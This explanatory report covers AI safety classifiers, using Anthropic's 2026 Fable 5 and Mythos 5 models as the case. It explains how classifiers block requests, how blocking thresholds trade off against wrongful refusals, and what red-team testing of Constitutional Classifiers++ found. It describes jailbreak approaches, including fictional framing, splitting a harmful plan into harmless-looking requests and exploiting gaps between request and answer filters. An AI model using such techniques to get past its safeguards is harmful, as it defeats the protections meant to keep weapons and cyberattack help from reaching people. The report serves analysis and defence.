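# Safety classifiers for frontier AI: their cost to legitimate users and whether governments should approve them

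## What safety classifiers are and how they refuse requests

A safety classifier is an automated filter for an AI model. It is itself a smaller AI system that reads users' requests or the model's answers and blocks those it scores as potentially harmful. Developers add classifiers to frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far) mainly to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.

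Dangerous requests and useful ones often look alike. A hospital's staff and an extortionist might use nearly the same words to ask a model to find weaknesses in the hospital's software. A stricter classifier stops more extortionists, but it also stops more of the hospital's staff. This trade-off became a public matter in June 2026, when the US government cleared Claude Fable 5, a model whose classifiers the developer had tightened in talks with officials.

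### One model, two products

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted. Fable 5 is available to anyone and has strict classifiers. Mythos 5 has looser limits and was available at launch only to a small group of vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. In April, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, its first model of this strength, to a similar group, saying that a general release would require stronger safeguards.

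Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, so the difference in their performance shows fairly directly what the classifiers withhold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June launch describes a test in which a model starts from known crashes in the Firefox browser and tries to build a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to break in. Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that answers in Fable 5's place when a classifier fires, succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic gave no separate score for Fable 5 because its classifiers fired so consistently on tests of this kind that it performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. This comparison covers only straightforward requests, so it doesn't show what a determined person could get by trying to trick the classifiers.

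Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same split as for the first pair of models, with Fable available to all users and Mythos to organisations that apply and pass a check. Mythos has looser limits, but the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which admits security professionals to Mythos, still prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data for all users, including those who have been vetted.

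### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a programmer using Fable 5 in a web browser pastes in code from a company's login page and asks whether a stranger could use it to get in.

An input classifier checks the request itself. In the simplest design, it reads the text and scores it. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes a cybersecurity filter with two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic. The probe is a small detector attached to the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Whatever the probe flags goes to a separate language model that Anthropic has trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Using two stages presumably saves computation, since the probe reuses work the model is already doing, while running a second language model on every request would require much more.

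If the request passes that check, the model may still refuse it, because developers train models to decline dangerous requests. The user sometimes gets a reply saying the model cannot help, which may feel the same as a classifier block. But that refusal is an answer the model has learned to give, whereas the classifier is a separate system. The developer can retrain the classifier, tighten it or switch it off for certain customers without changing the model, which is what allows Fable and Mythos to exist as a pair.

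An output classifier then checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The original paper on Anthropic's method, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, describes output classifiers that make predictions while the text is still streaming. This catches cases that are hard to catch from the question alone, where an innocent-sounding question draws out a dangerous reply.

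These checks run throughout a conversation, so a model that works on a task for hours can be blocked well into the job. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 had up to 300 turns to attack the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Its safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, on average after 27 turns.

If the programmer is using Fable 5 in the web, desktop or mobile app, the request automatically falls back to a less capable Opus model, and a notice shows which model answered. Companies that build their own software on Fable 5 get a plain refusal by default, with a category giving the reason, but can opt in to the fallback. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than an outright refusal. That is surely right for most questions, but the fallback is less useful to someone who chose Fable because Opus was not good enough.

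Some misuse becomes visible only after many requests, because an attacker can split a plan into pieces that each look harmless. Anthropic therefore requires 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic from business customers. It searches the records for such attacks and for harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the full set of safeguards "defense in depth". No single layer is reliable, but Anthropic hopes that if an attacker gets past one, another will stop them.

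### From written rules to a trained filter

A classifier starts with a document that lists, in ordinary language, what is in scope, and so should be blocked, and what is out of scope. Anthropic calls this document a constitution, though it uses the same word for its separate statement of the values it wants Claude to hold. As an example of the distinction, Anthropic says Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

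Developers generate training examples because nobody could collect enough real requests for weapons. In Anthropic's published method for its first constitutional classifiers, the developer uses the constitution to generate many synthetic requests and answers, some harmless and some harmful. Before training the classifier on them, it varies their style and language so that the classifier does not learn to react to only one phrasing. For Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, Anthropic started with a set of harmful exchanges and altered them to resemble the tricks it most feared. It then kept adding new attacks generated by its own automated attackers. It also weighted the data towards long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because it believed that these are what make widespread abuse possible.

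The trained classifier in effect gives each request a score, and a higher score means the request is more likely to be harmful. Training doesn't determine the score above which the system blocks a request, so the developer has to choose this blocking threshold.

To change what a classifier blocks, a developer has to repeat the process of building it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company did this when it wanted Fable 5 to answer more everyday health questions. Anthropic rewrote the constitution with detailed exemptions for benign uses and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful material. The work took several weeks.

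The classifier does not apply the constitution's rules directly. It is trained on examples derived from them, and it will get some cases wrong in ways that reading the constitution would not reveal. A reader can learn from the constitution what the developer meant to block, but has to test the classifier to find out what it actually blocks.

### The ways a classifier goes wrong

A **false positive** is a legitimate request that the classifier blocks, such as a nurse's question about a patient's blood results that triggers the biology filter. A **false negative** is a harmful request that the classifier allows, such as a request for a program that locks every file on an office network, which the user describes as a backup tool. For any given classifier, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other.

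Developers do not treat the two errors as equally bad. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, because a few of them may be harmful. These requests make up the **safety margin**. A student's request for help with a bug in a password checker may fall within it. The developer expects to block some harmless requests like this one and accepts that. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any of its earlier launches.

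A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should have blocked. A familiar example is asking for a scene in a novel where a character explains, in full working detail, how to break into a bank's network. Some jailbreaks only unlock responses within the safety margin, which were probably harmless anyway. Others unlock one particular harmful behaviour. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most, because they work across a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule these out, so it aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

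For other requests, the right answer is itself unclear. A **dual-use request** is one whose answer could serve either a beneficial or a harmful purpose. For example, the owner of a small online shop might ask the model to look for security holes in the shop's website, and a thief would make the same request. Even a classifier that interpreted the request perfectly could not determine who sent it. Biology has many such cases. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and Anthropic points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

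Dual use also makes errors harder to count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, describes false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. If Fable turns away a professional whom a bank has hired to test its defences, the refusal is not a false positive under that definition, because Anthropic intends to block that kind of work for general users. The tester, whose work is legitimate, would count it as an error. Any published error rate therefore depends on which uses the classifier is meant to block.

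### Three decisions inside one refusal

Any block results from at least three decisions, so people who complain that a model refuses too much or too little may be complaining about different things.

Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. The system card adds work on building frontier AI models, because Anthropic worries about speeding up rivals who may lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic lists fraud, cheating in video games and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets as outside the scope of its cybersecurity classifiers, although separate classifiers block some of these. Coverage therefore doesn't depend only on how much harm a subject involves, since ordinary fraud hurts many people, while Anthropic calls the severity of the risk from rival AI developers uncertain.

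Developers also have to decide which requests within a subject to block. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It prohibits work such as writing ransomware, which helps attackers far more than defenders. It also blocks what it calls high-risk dual use, such as breaking into a system to test its security, until it can better limit access to people it can trust. Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, is supposed to get through much of the time, and benign work, such as debugging or installing security patches, always.

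Allowed and blocked requests can be very similar. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, which programmers write, but the classifiers block the same search in compiled binaries, the form in which software ships, because attackers more often have only the binary. The boundary can also shift without a change in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so more of this work should in principle become acceptable each time a competitor releases a stronger model.

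Finally, developers decide how much error to tolerate when they choose where to put the threshold and how wide to make the safety margin. Two developers could adopt the same subjects and the same written rules and still block very different shares of requests.

When a student asks Fable how manufacturers grow the virus for a live vaccine, the answer may come from Opus instead. The developer may have decided to block nearly all of biology, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. The rules may allow most biology but forbid questions about growing pathogens. Or the rules may allow the question, but the classifier flagged it because the developer had set the threshold low. The student sees the same notice in each case, but the remedies differ. The developer could stop blocking the whole subject in the first case and rewrite the rule in the second. In the third, it could raise the threshold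 and accept more risk, or build a more accurate classifier.

In practice, the distinction between the line and the margin is unclear. Anthropic says it does not consider low-risk dual use highly concerning, but it blocks a large fraction of it as part of the safety margin. Roughly, a request is over the line if the developer would still block it with a classifier that never misread anything. Otherwise, the request is in the margin, and the user is refused because the classifier is imprecise.

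The distinction matters because the three decisions require different kinds of knowledge. Choosing the subjects is largely a judgement about which harms are grave enough to justify a filter. Drawing the line requires people who know how penetration testers or virologists work. Choosing an error rate means weighing inconvenience to many legitimate users against a small chance of something terrible. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic made all three choices itself. Three days later it suspended the model in response to a government order, and on 1 July it restored access with a classifier that blocked more. The events of June did not settle whether the developer, a government or some other body should make these decisions, or whether the same party should make all three.

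## Choosing how much to block: the two kinds of error

The choice of an error rate is the only one of the three decisions behind a refusal that a developer can partly reduce to arithmetic. People worked out the short calculation for problems like card fraud and medical diagnosis long before anyone applied it to language models. It requires estimates of how common harmful requests are, how well the classifier separates them from legitimate ones, and how much harm results from a wrongful block and from a missed harmful request. Developers can measure most of these at least roughly, but nobody has a good estimate of the harm from a missed harmful request, and the result depends heavily on that estimate.

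### The error curve

Suppose a developer has a large set of requests that experts have labelled as harmful or legitimate. It runs the classifier on all of them and tries a range of blocking thresholds. Each threshold gives two percentages, the share of harmful requests caught and the share of legitimate requests blocked. Plotting the first against the second produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Both percentages are zero when the threshold is so high that the classifier blocks nothing, and 100% when it is so low that the classifier blocks everything. A classifier that scored requests at random would produce a straight diagonal line between those two points. A good classifier's curve rises steeply at first, because it catches most of the harmful requests before it blocks many legitimate ones.

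Changing the threshold only moves the classifier to a different point on this curve. To catch more harmful requests without blocking more legitimate ones, the developer needs a better classifier, which shifts the whole curve.

The effect of changing the threshold depends on the requests. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports tests of a filter around a language model at different thresholds. On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions, the system answered few prompts across a wide range of thresholds. On the unsafe part of XSTest, which pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that resemble them, it answered substantially more prompts as the threshold rose. A developer who tested only on AdvBench might conclude that relaxing the filter would barely increase the number of harmful prompts the system answers.

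A high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model is safe. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) covers 21 language models and finds almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% and complied with 0.3%. Airavata is poor at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and no choice of threshold would fix that. The study measured the models' own refusals rather than blocks by a separate classifier, but the same reasoning applies to classifiers.

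A developer can change a classifier's threshold and improve its accuracy in the same release. Anthropic chose a wider cybersecurity safety margin for Fable 5.1, yet says that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. Lowering the threshold could not have reduced false positives by itself.

### When to block a single request

Take one request and call the probability that it is harmful p. Let L be the expected loss from letting a harmful request through, and B the cost of blocking a legitimate one. If the developer allows the request, the expected loss is p × L. If it blocks the request, there is a probability of 1 − p that it has turned away a legitimate user, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × B. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

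p × L > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B / (B + L).

If missing a harmful request does 999 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a legitimate one, the developer should block any request with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Almost all the requests blocked near that threshold will be legitimate, but blocking them is still the right decision on these numbers. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the familiar example of a bank, which can reasonably decline a large card payment even when it is most likely legitimate.

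Doctors have a version of the same rule, which *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. A doctor who can't do any more tests should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), where benefit is how much treatment helps a sick patient and harm is how much it hurts a healthy one. Because only the ratio matters, whoever sets a classifier's threshold doesn't need to put an absolute value on a blocked request, but they do have to decide how many legitimate requests they would block to stop one harmful one. However, according to the paper, clinicians have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

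The rule also works only if p is a real probability, and a classifier's raw score usually isn't one. Developers choose the mix of harmful and harmless cases in the training data, and Elkan proves a formula for correcting a classifier's estimates when real cases have a different mix. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, and it then rates a request as 99% likely to be harmful. If only 1 in 100,000 real requests is harmful, the corrected probability is about 0.1%.

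It's also easy to count the same uncertainty twice, a mistake that Djulbegovic and colleagues describe in medicine. If p is the chance that the person asking means harm, L should be discounted because many would-be attackers fail. But if p is the chance that the request leads to actual damage, it already accounts for those failures, and L should not be discounted for them again.

### A worked example

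Consider a service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the legitimate ones. These figures are invented, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. On an average day the results are:

| | Harmful requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | about 50,000 |
| Allowed | 1 | about 9,950,000 |

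Only about 0.2% of the blocks are correct. If a wrongful block costs $1, the developer's users lose about $50,000 a day to stop 99 harmful requests, or roughly $505 for each. The classifier is therefore worth using if the expected loss from a harmful request is above about $505. This matches the threshold rule, since B / (B + L) is about 0.2% when B is $1 and L is $505.

The share of correct blocks is so low because harmful requests are rare, and people tend to overlook this when they read that a detector is 99% accurate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the problem for systems that monitor computer networks. He assumed a small site that logs a million records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to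 be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduced that share only slightly, to about 58%, so the false-alarm rate largely determined whether the alarms were worth reading.

Tests of AI safeguards can hide how many alerts would be false in real use, because researchers fill the tests with attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples in eleven evaluations. One of their detectors scored 0.879 on a common summary of the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At an attack rate of 2%, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

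The base rate also depends on what counts as harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict unethical actions by a model, uses a figure of 8% for malicious user queries. At that rate, about 95% of the blocks in the worked example would be correct, with the same classifier. But so high a figure presumably includes many kinds of petty misconduct, for which L would be far smaller. The calculation is meaningful only if the base rate and L use the same definition of harm.

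Axelsson worried that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would start to ignore them all. A classifier that blocks automatically doesn't rely on someone responding to each alarm, so 0.2% isn't by itself a reason to switch it off. It does mean that no human team could realistically check every block.

The decision to tighten the threshold should depend on the cost of stopping each extra harmful request, not on the $505 average over everything the classifier blocks. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold so that the classifier catches 99.5% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of legitimate ones. On average, it stops half an extra harmful request a day and blocks another 50,000 legitimate ones, so each extra harmful request stopped costs about $100,000. If L is $10,000, the tightening is a mistake, even though the classifier as a whole is still worth running at an average cost of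 about $1,005 per harmful request stopped.

Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that the best threshold for a given curve depends on a single ratio: the frequency of harmful cases times the cost of missing one, divided by the frequency of legitimate cases times the cost of blocking one. If harmful requests are half as common as the developer thought, the effect is the same as halving L. In the example, with L at $1 million, the developer should keep tightening the threshold as long as blocking another percentage point of legitimate requests also blocks at least another tenth of a point of harmful ones.

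### Whoever estimates L largely sets the standard

The worked example also has an upper limit on L. The classifier still misses one harmful request a day. If the expected loss from that request were more than about $9.95 million, the developer would do better to shut down the whole service and give up the remaining 9.95 million legitimate answers, worth $1 each. The classifier is therefore worth running for any L between $505 and $9.95 million, and the upper limit is nearly 20,000 times the lower one. Reasonable people could disagree about whether L falls in that range and, if it does, where.

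L is hard to estimate because it is the product of several unknowns. Some people who ask for harmful help never act on it. Others would have succeeded without the model, or will fail even with its help. Suppose one harmful request in 100 leads to a successful attack that would not otherwise have happened, and such an attack costs $1 million on average. Then L is $10,000. If the proportion is one in 10,000, L is $100 and the classifier isn't worth running. Both guesses sound plausible, and nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened under a different threshold.

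Developers do see some misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. These cases are useful evidence of who attempts misuse and how, but much weaker evidence of how much damage the operations would have done if nobody had stopped them.

B is easier to estimate. A developer can ask users what they lost because of a block, measure how long a stalled job takes to finish by other means, or count the customers who leave. These estimates might be wrong by a factor of ten, but probably not a thousand.

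When L is much larger than B, the threshold is close to B/L, so raising L tenfold lowers the threshold about tenfold. Whoever provides the value of L therefore largely sets the refusal standard, even if someone else trains the classifier and chooses its settings. That person's incentives matter somewhat as a result. An official might expect more blame for an attack than for a million interrupted debugging sessions, and a company might lose customers to a more permissive rival.

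How much L matters depends on the curve. If the classifier separates harmful from legitimate requests cleanly, a wide range of thresholds gives nearly the same result, as with the AdvBench prompts, so people with very different views of L can accept the same setting. Disagreement about L matters most for dual-use requests, which even a good classifier can't separate by their wording.

### Long tasks, retries and fallbacks

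The simple rule treats each request separately, but people increasingly give whole jobs to agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves. An agent might make 200 requests to finish a job. If each request has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance that at least one is wrongly blocked is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. For a chat of ten requests, the chance is about 5%.

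An average across all sessions can hide this. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure of little use to someone running 200-step jobs. Outside testers found a large difference between kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of tasks in a general index, and that the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. Length may not explain the whole gap, because the long tasks included science questions that set off the classifiers.

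Wrongful blocks aren't really independent either. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested several guards, which are filters that check an agent's actions against a policy, on the same recorded tasks. One guard blocked 4.7% of permitted actions and interrupted 12.2% of harmless tasks. Another blocked 2.4% of permitted actions but interrupted only 2.8% of harmless tasks, which suggests that its mistakes were clustered in a few tasks. Clustering spares most users, but the rest are blocked repeatedly. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes one way this can happen. The checks cover files and search results as well as the user's messages, and a request that caused one block may cause another if it stays in the conversation.

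B is also different for agents, because a block in the middle of an overnight job can waste the whole night's work. Even if $1 were right for chats, it would be a poor estimate for agents.

Attackers can also try repeatedly, so a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests won't necessarily stop 99% of attackers. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 69 times has an even chance of getting at least one request through. In practice, an attacker might learn from each block and succeed sooner, or the classifier might recognise every variation of the same request.

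Banning accounts helps. If the developer closes an account at its fifth block, the same attacker has less than a 5% chance of success before needing a new account. But a legitimate agent that makes 200 requests every day would be wrongly blocked once a day on average and reach the limit within a week. So a developer can't decide whom to ban just by counting blocks. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem in network security, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the system useless, and proposes waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond.

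Anthropic also makes some retries cost money by charging for certain requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output. It does this "to disrupt coordinated attacks". The charge applies to biology, distillation and work on building frontier models, where the company says its false positive rates are lowest. It doesn't apply to cybersecurity blocks of this kind, so fewer legitimate users are charged for requests blocked by mistake.

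Falling back to a weaker model lowers both quantities in the rule. The legitimate user loses only the difference between the two models' answers, but the block also prevents less harm, because the attacker may still get something from the weaker model. The value of the fallback depends on which of the two falls further. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures cut Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. The fallback therefore recovered most of what blocking took away on that test. On the Firefox exploit test, Opus 4.8 succeeded about a tenth as often as Mythos 5, so an attacker switched to Opus 4.8 would have lost most of the benefit.

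Suppose falling back to a weaker model reduces the cost of a wrongful block from $1 to 10 cents, and reduces the loss prevented by a correct block from $1,000 to $900. The threshold for blocking then falls from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. A good fallback therefore justifies blocking more requests, which is reasonable for users whom the weaker model serves almost as well but bad for those who need the stronger one.

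### Counting only the extra help

L should cover only harm that the model adds. If an attacker could get the same answer from a search engine or another company's model, blocking the request prevents little harm. Anthropic similarly defines "uplift" as information or advice that malicious actors couldn't have received from other sources.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output is rated zero.

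In the June dispute, researchers had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On that evidence, L for the demonstration was close to zero. The company still trained a classifier to block the technique, even though this meant more wrongful blocks during routine coding. That choice could be defensible if the technique might later have unlocked something worse, but this claim about future requests needs its own evidence.

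Estimates of B have to treat alternatives in the same way. Elkan warns that people often make mistakes by measuring different costs from different baselines. If a freely available model can help the attacker, it can probably help the legitimate user too, in which case a wrongful block only causes the trouble of switching.

Comparing a model with existing tools can still understate the harm. A model may do what an expert can already do, but a thousand times faster, and the speed itself can be dangerous. Anthropic allows for this by giving its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that significantly accelerate experts. Also, if two developers offer the same dangerous help, each can truthfully say that its own classifier would prevent almost nothing, even though the two classifiers together could prevent a great deal. One developer can't do much about that alone, which is one reason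 to consider a standard that covers several developers.

### Catastrophic losses

The obvious objection is that some losses are too large for the formula. If a model helps somebody start a pandemic, L seems so large that the threshold falls to practically zero and the developer should block everything. The numbers going into the formula would also be guesses. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. No experiment can show whether a missed harmful request raises its probability by one in a billion or one in a million. If the increase is one in a billion, L is $10,000 and the classifier in the worked example is well worth running. If it is one in a million, L is $10 million and the developer should shut the service down.

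I think that part of the objection is right.

For pandemics, no one should trust the formula's threshold to within a factor of ten, or perhaps a thousand. But the developer need not block everything, because most requests have nothing to do with pathogens and it can block one dangerous subject while leaving the others open. Anthropic did roughly this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. It explained that misuse could be catastrophic and said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

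Blocking can also do very great harm. A blocked request might have helped a hospital close a security hole or a laboratory develop a vaccine sooner. If remote chances of disaster count towards L, remote chances of preventing one should count towards B. The two may differ in size, and for pathogens the danger may well outweigh the benefit, but leaving either out would decide the question before they had been compared.

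Even a developer that refuses to estimate L implies a value for it by choosing a threshold. A developer that counts a wrongful block as $1 and blocks requests with more than one chance in 10,000 of being harmful is acting as if L were about $10,000. Working backwards like this is probably the best use of the formula when losses could be catastrophic, because other people can then judge whether the implied figure is sensible and fits the developer's decisions about other subjects.

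Another approach is to set a limit on the acceptable risk and then block as few legitimate requests as possible within it. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic each year. If the classifier misses one harmful request a day, staying within that limit requires each miss to have no more than about a 1 in 3.7 million chance of causing a pandemic. This avoids putting a dollar value on a pandemic, but somebody still has to estimate how likely a missed request is to cause one.

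## How far better classifiers ease the trade-off

People who disagree about L can still agree on wanting a more accurate classifier. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its weapons classifiers, and by early 2026 they refused only about one request in 2,000. But that average is a poor guide to how often chemists, biologists and security staff are refused, and in tests in those fields, models still refuse a lot of ordinary work.

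### The first constitutional classifiers

In January 2025 Anthropic described a pair of filters, one checking the request and the other checking the answer as the model wrote it. It built a prototype to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, here meaning a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by Anthropic's estimate, and none succeeded. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

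Anthropic then wrote a much longer list of harmless topics, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. When it applied the improved method to the prototype's rules, the new classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic. They also stopped more of the attacks that testers had tried on the prototype, so looser thresholds can't explain the whole drop in refusals. However, the comparison favours the new classifiers, because the testers had designed those attacks to beat the prototype.

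The figures that Anthropic usually quotes come from a narrower version, which covered only chemical weapons. Claude's training alone stopped 14% of a large set of machine-generated attacks, and adding the classifiers raised that to 95%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals were lower than 1.74%, presumably because these classifiers covered only one kind of weapon.

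Anthropic set the thresholds by capping wrongful blocks and then choosing the settings that caught the most attacks within that cap. The opposite approach would start with a limit on acceptable risk. Anthropic's method suits a company that knows how many refusals its customers will tolerate but doesn't know L.

With wrongful blocks held fixed, larger classifiers caught more attacks, and so did classifiers trained on more data. Including examples of harmless requests improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%. These examples teach a classifier what to allow. A classifier that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry gives both high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to keep refusals tolerable, and more attacks get through.

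### Why the 2026 design does better

In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. An answer can look harmless by itself but be dangerous as the reply to a particular question, and attackers had learned to exploit this gap between the older design's two filters. The new design therefore uses a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The first version of this design increased the classifiers' compute use by half, because a larger model had to read every answer.

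To reduce the computing needed, Anthropic put a small classifier in front of the larger one. The small one screens every exchange and passes on only those it flags as suspicious. Its false alarms use some computing time but don't cause refusals by themselves, so it can be set to flag exchanges readily. In the final system, the first stage passes on about 5.5% of traffic and the system refuses 0.05%, so more than 99% of the flagged exchanges go through after a second check. The weakness is that a harmful exchange the first stage misses never reaches the second. In its early two-stage version, Anthropic set the first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its own test data.

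Anthropic then replaced the small classifier with an activation probe like the one in Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Probes take very little computation to run. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Anthropic estimates that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. The probe smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens so one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

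When an exchange reaches the second stage, the system combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's, giving them nearly equal weight. In Anthropic's tests, the combination stopped more attacks than either alone. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with those of classifiers that read the text, which tend to make the same mistakes as each other.

Anthropic tested four designs, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 one, which makes the effects of the changes easier to separate. In the table, a weakness is serious if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden weapons questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

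| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused | Computing cost of the classifiers (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

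The clearest gain is in computing cost. The final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version, although some of the saving came from more efficient classifier models and better engineering.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop must have come from something other than the new architecture, because the rebuilt 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. The original figure was also a noisy estimate from 5,000 conversations. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, and Anthropic found that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

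The evidence on robustness is suggestive but limited. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness. At the 2025 design's rate they would have found three or four, but even at that rate they would find one or none about one time in nine by chance. The three designs that read both sides of an exchange had a total of eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate. This is better evidence that reading both sides helps, though Anthropic changed the prizes and half of the questions partway through, so the attempts aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic published no figure for the final system comparable to the earlier 95%. The closest is from a test on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, in which the best probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed.

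Even with these doubts, a refusal rate of 0.05% would make a large difference. In the worked example, cutting wrongful blocks from 0.5% to 0.05% at the same detection rate would lower the cost of stopping each harmful request from about $505 to about $50. People could then disagree about L much more widely and still agree that the classifier was worth running.

### How an average hides a blocked field

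If a field accounts for one request in 2,000, a classifier that refused every request in that field and no others would have an average refusal rate of 0.05%. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that would be 5,000 refusals a day, all affecting the same small group of people.

Anthropic's 2025 tests showed a milder version of this. The chemical-weapons classifiers that raised the overall refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations, on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam for language models, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. So the error rate was higher for people with more advanced questions, who are also the most likely to need a frontier model.

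Anthropic found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, and attributed the mistakes to the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry. If that is right, the problem should shrink as classifiers improve. The 2026 paper gives no comparable breakdown by field, so it doesn't show how much the problem has shrunk.

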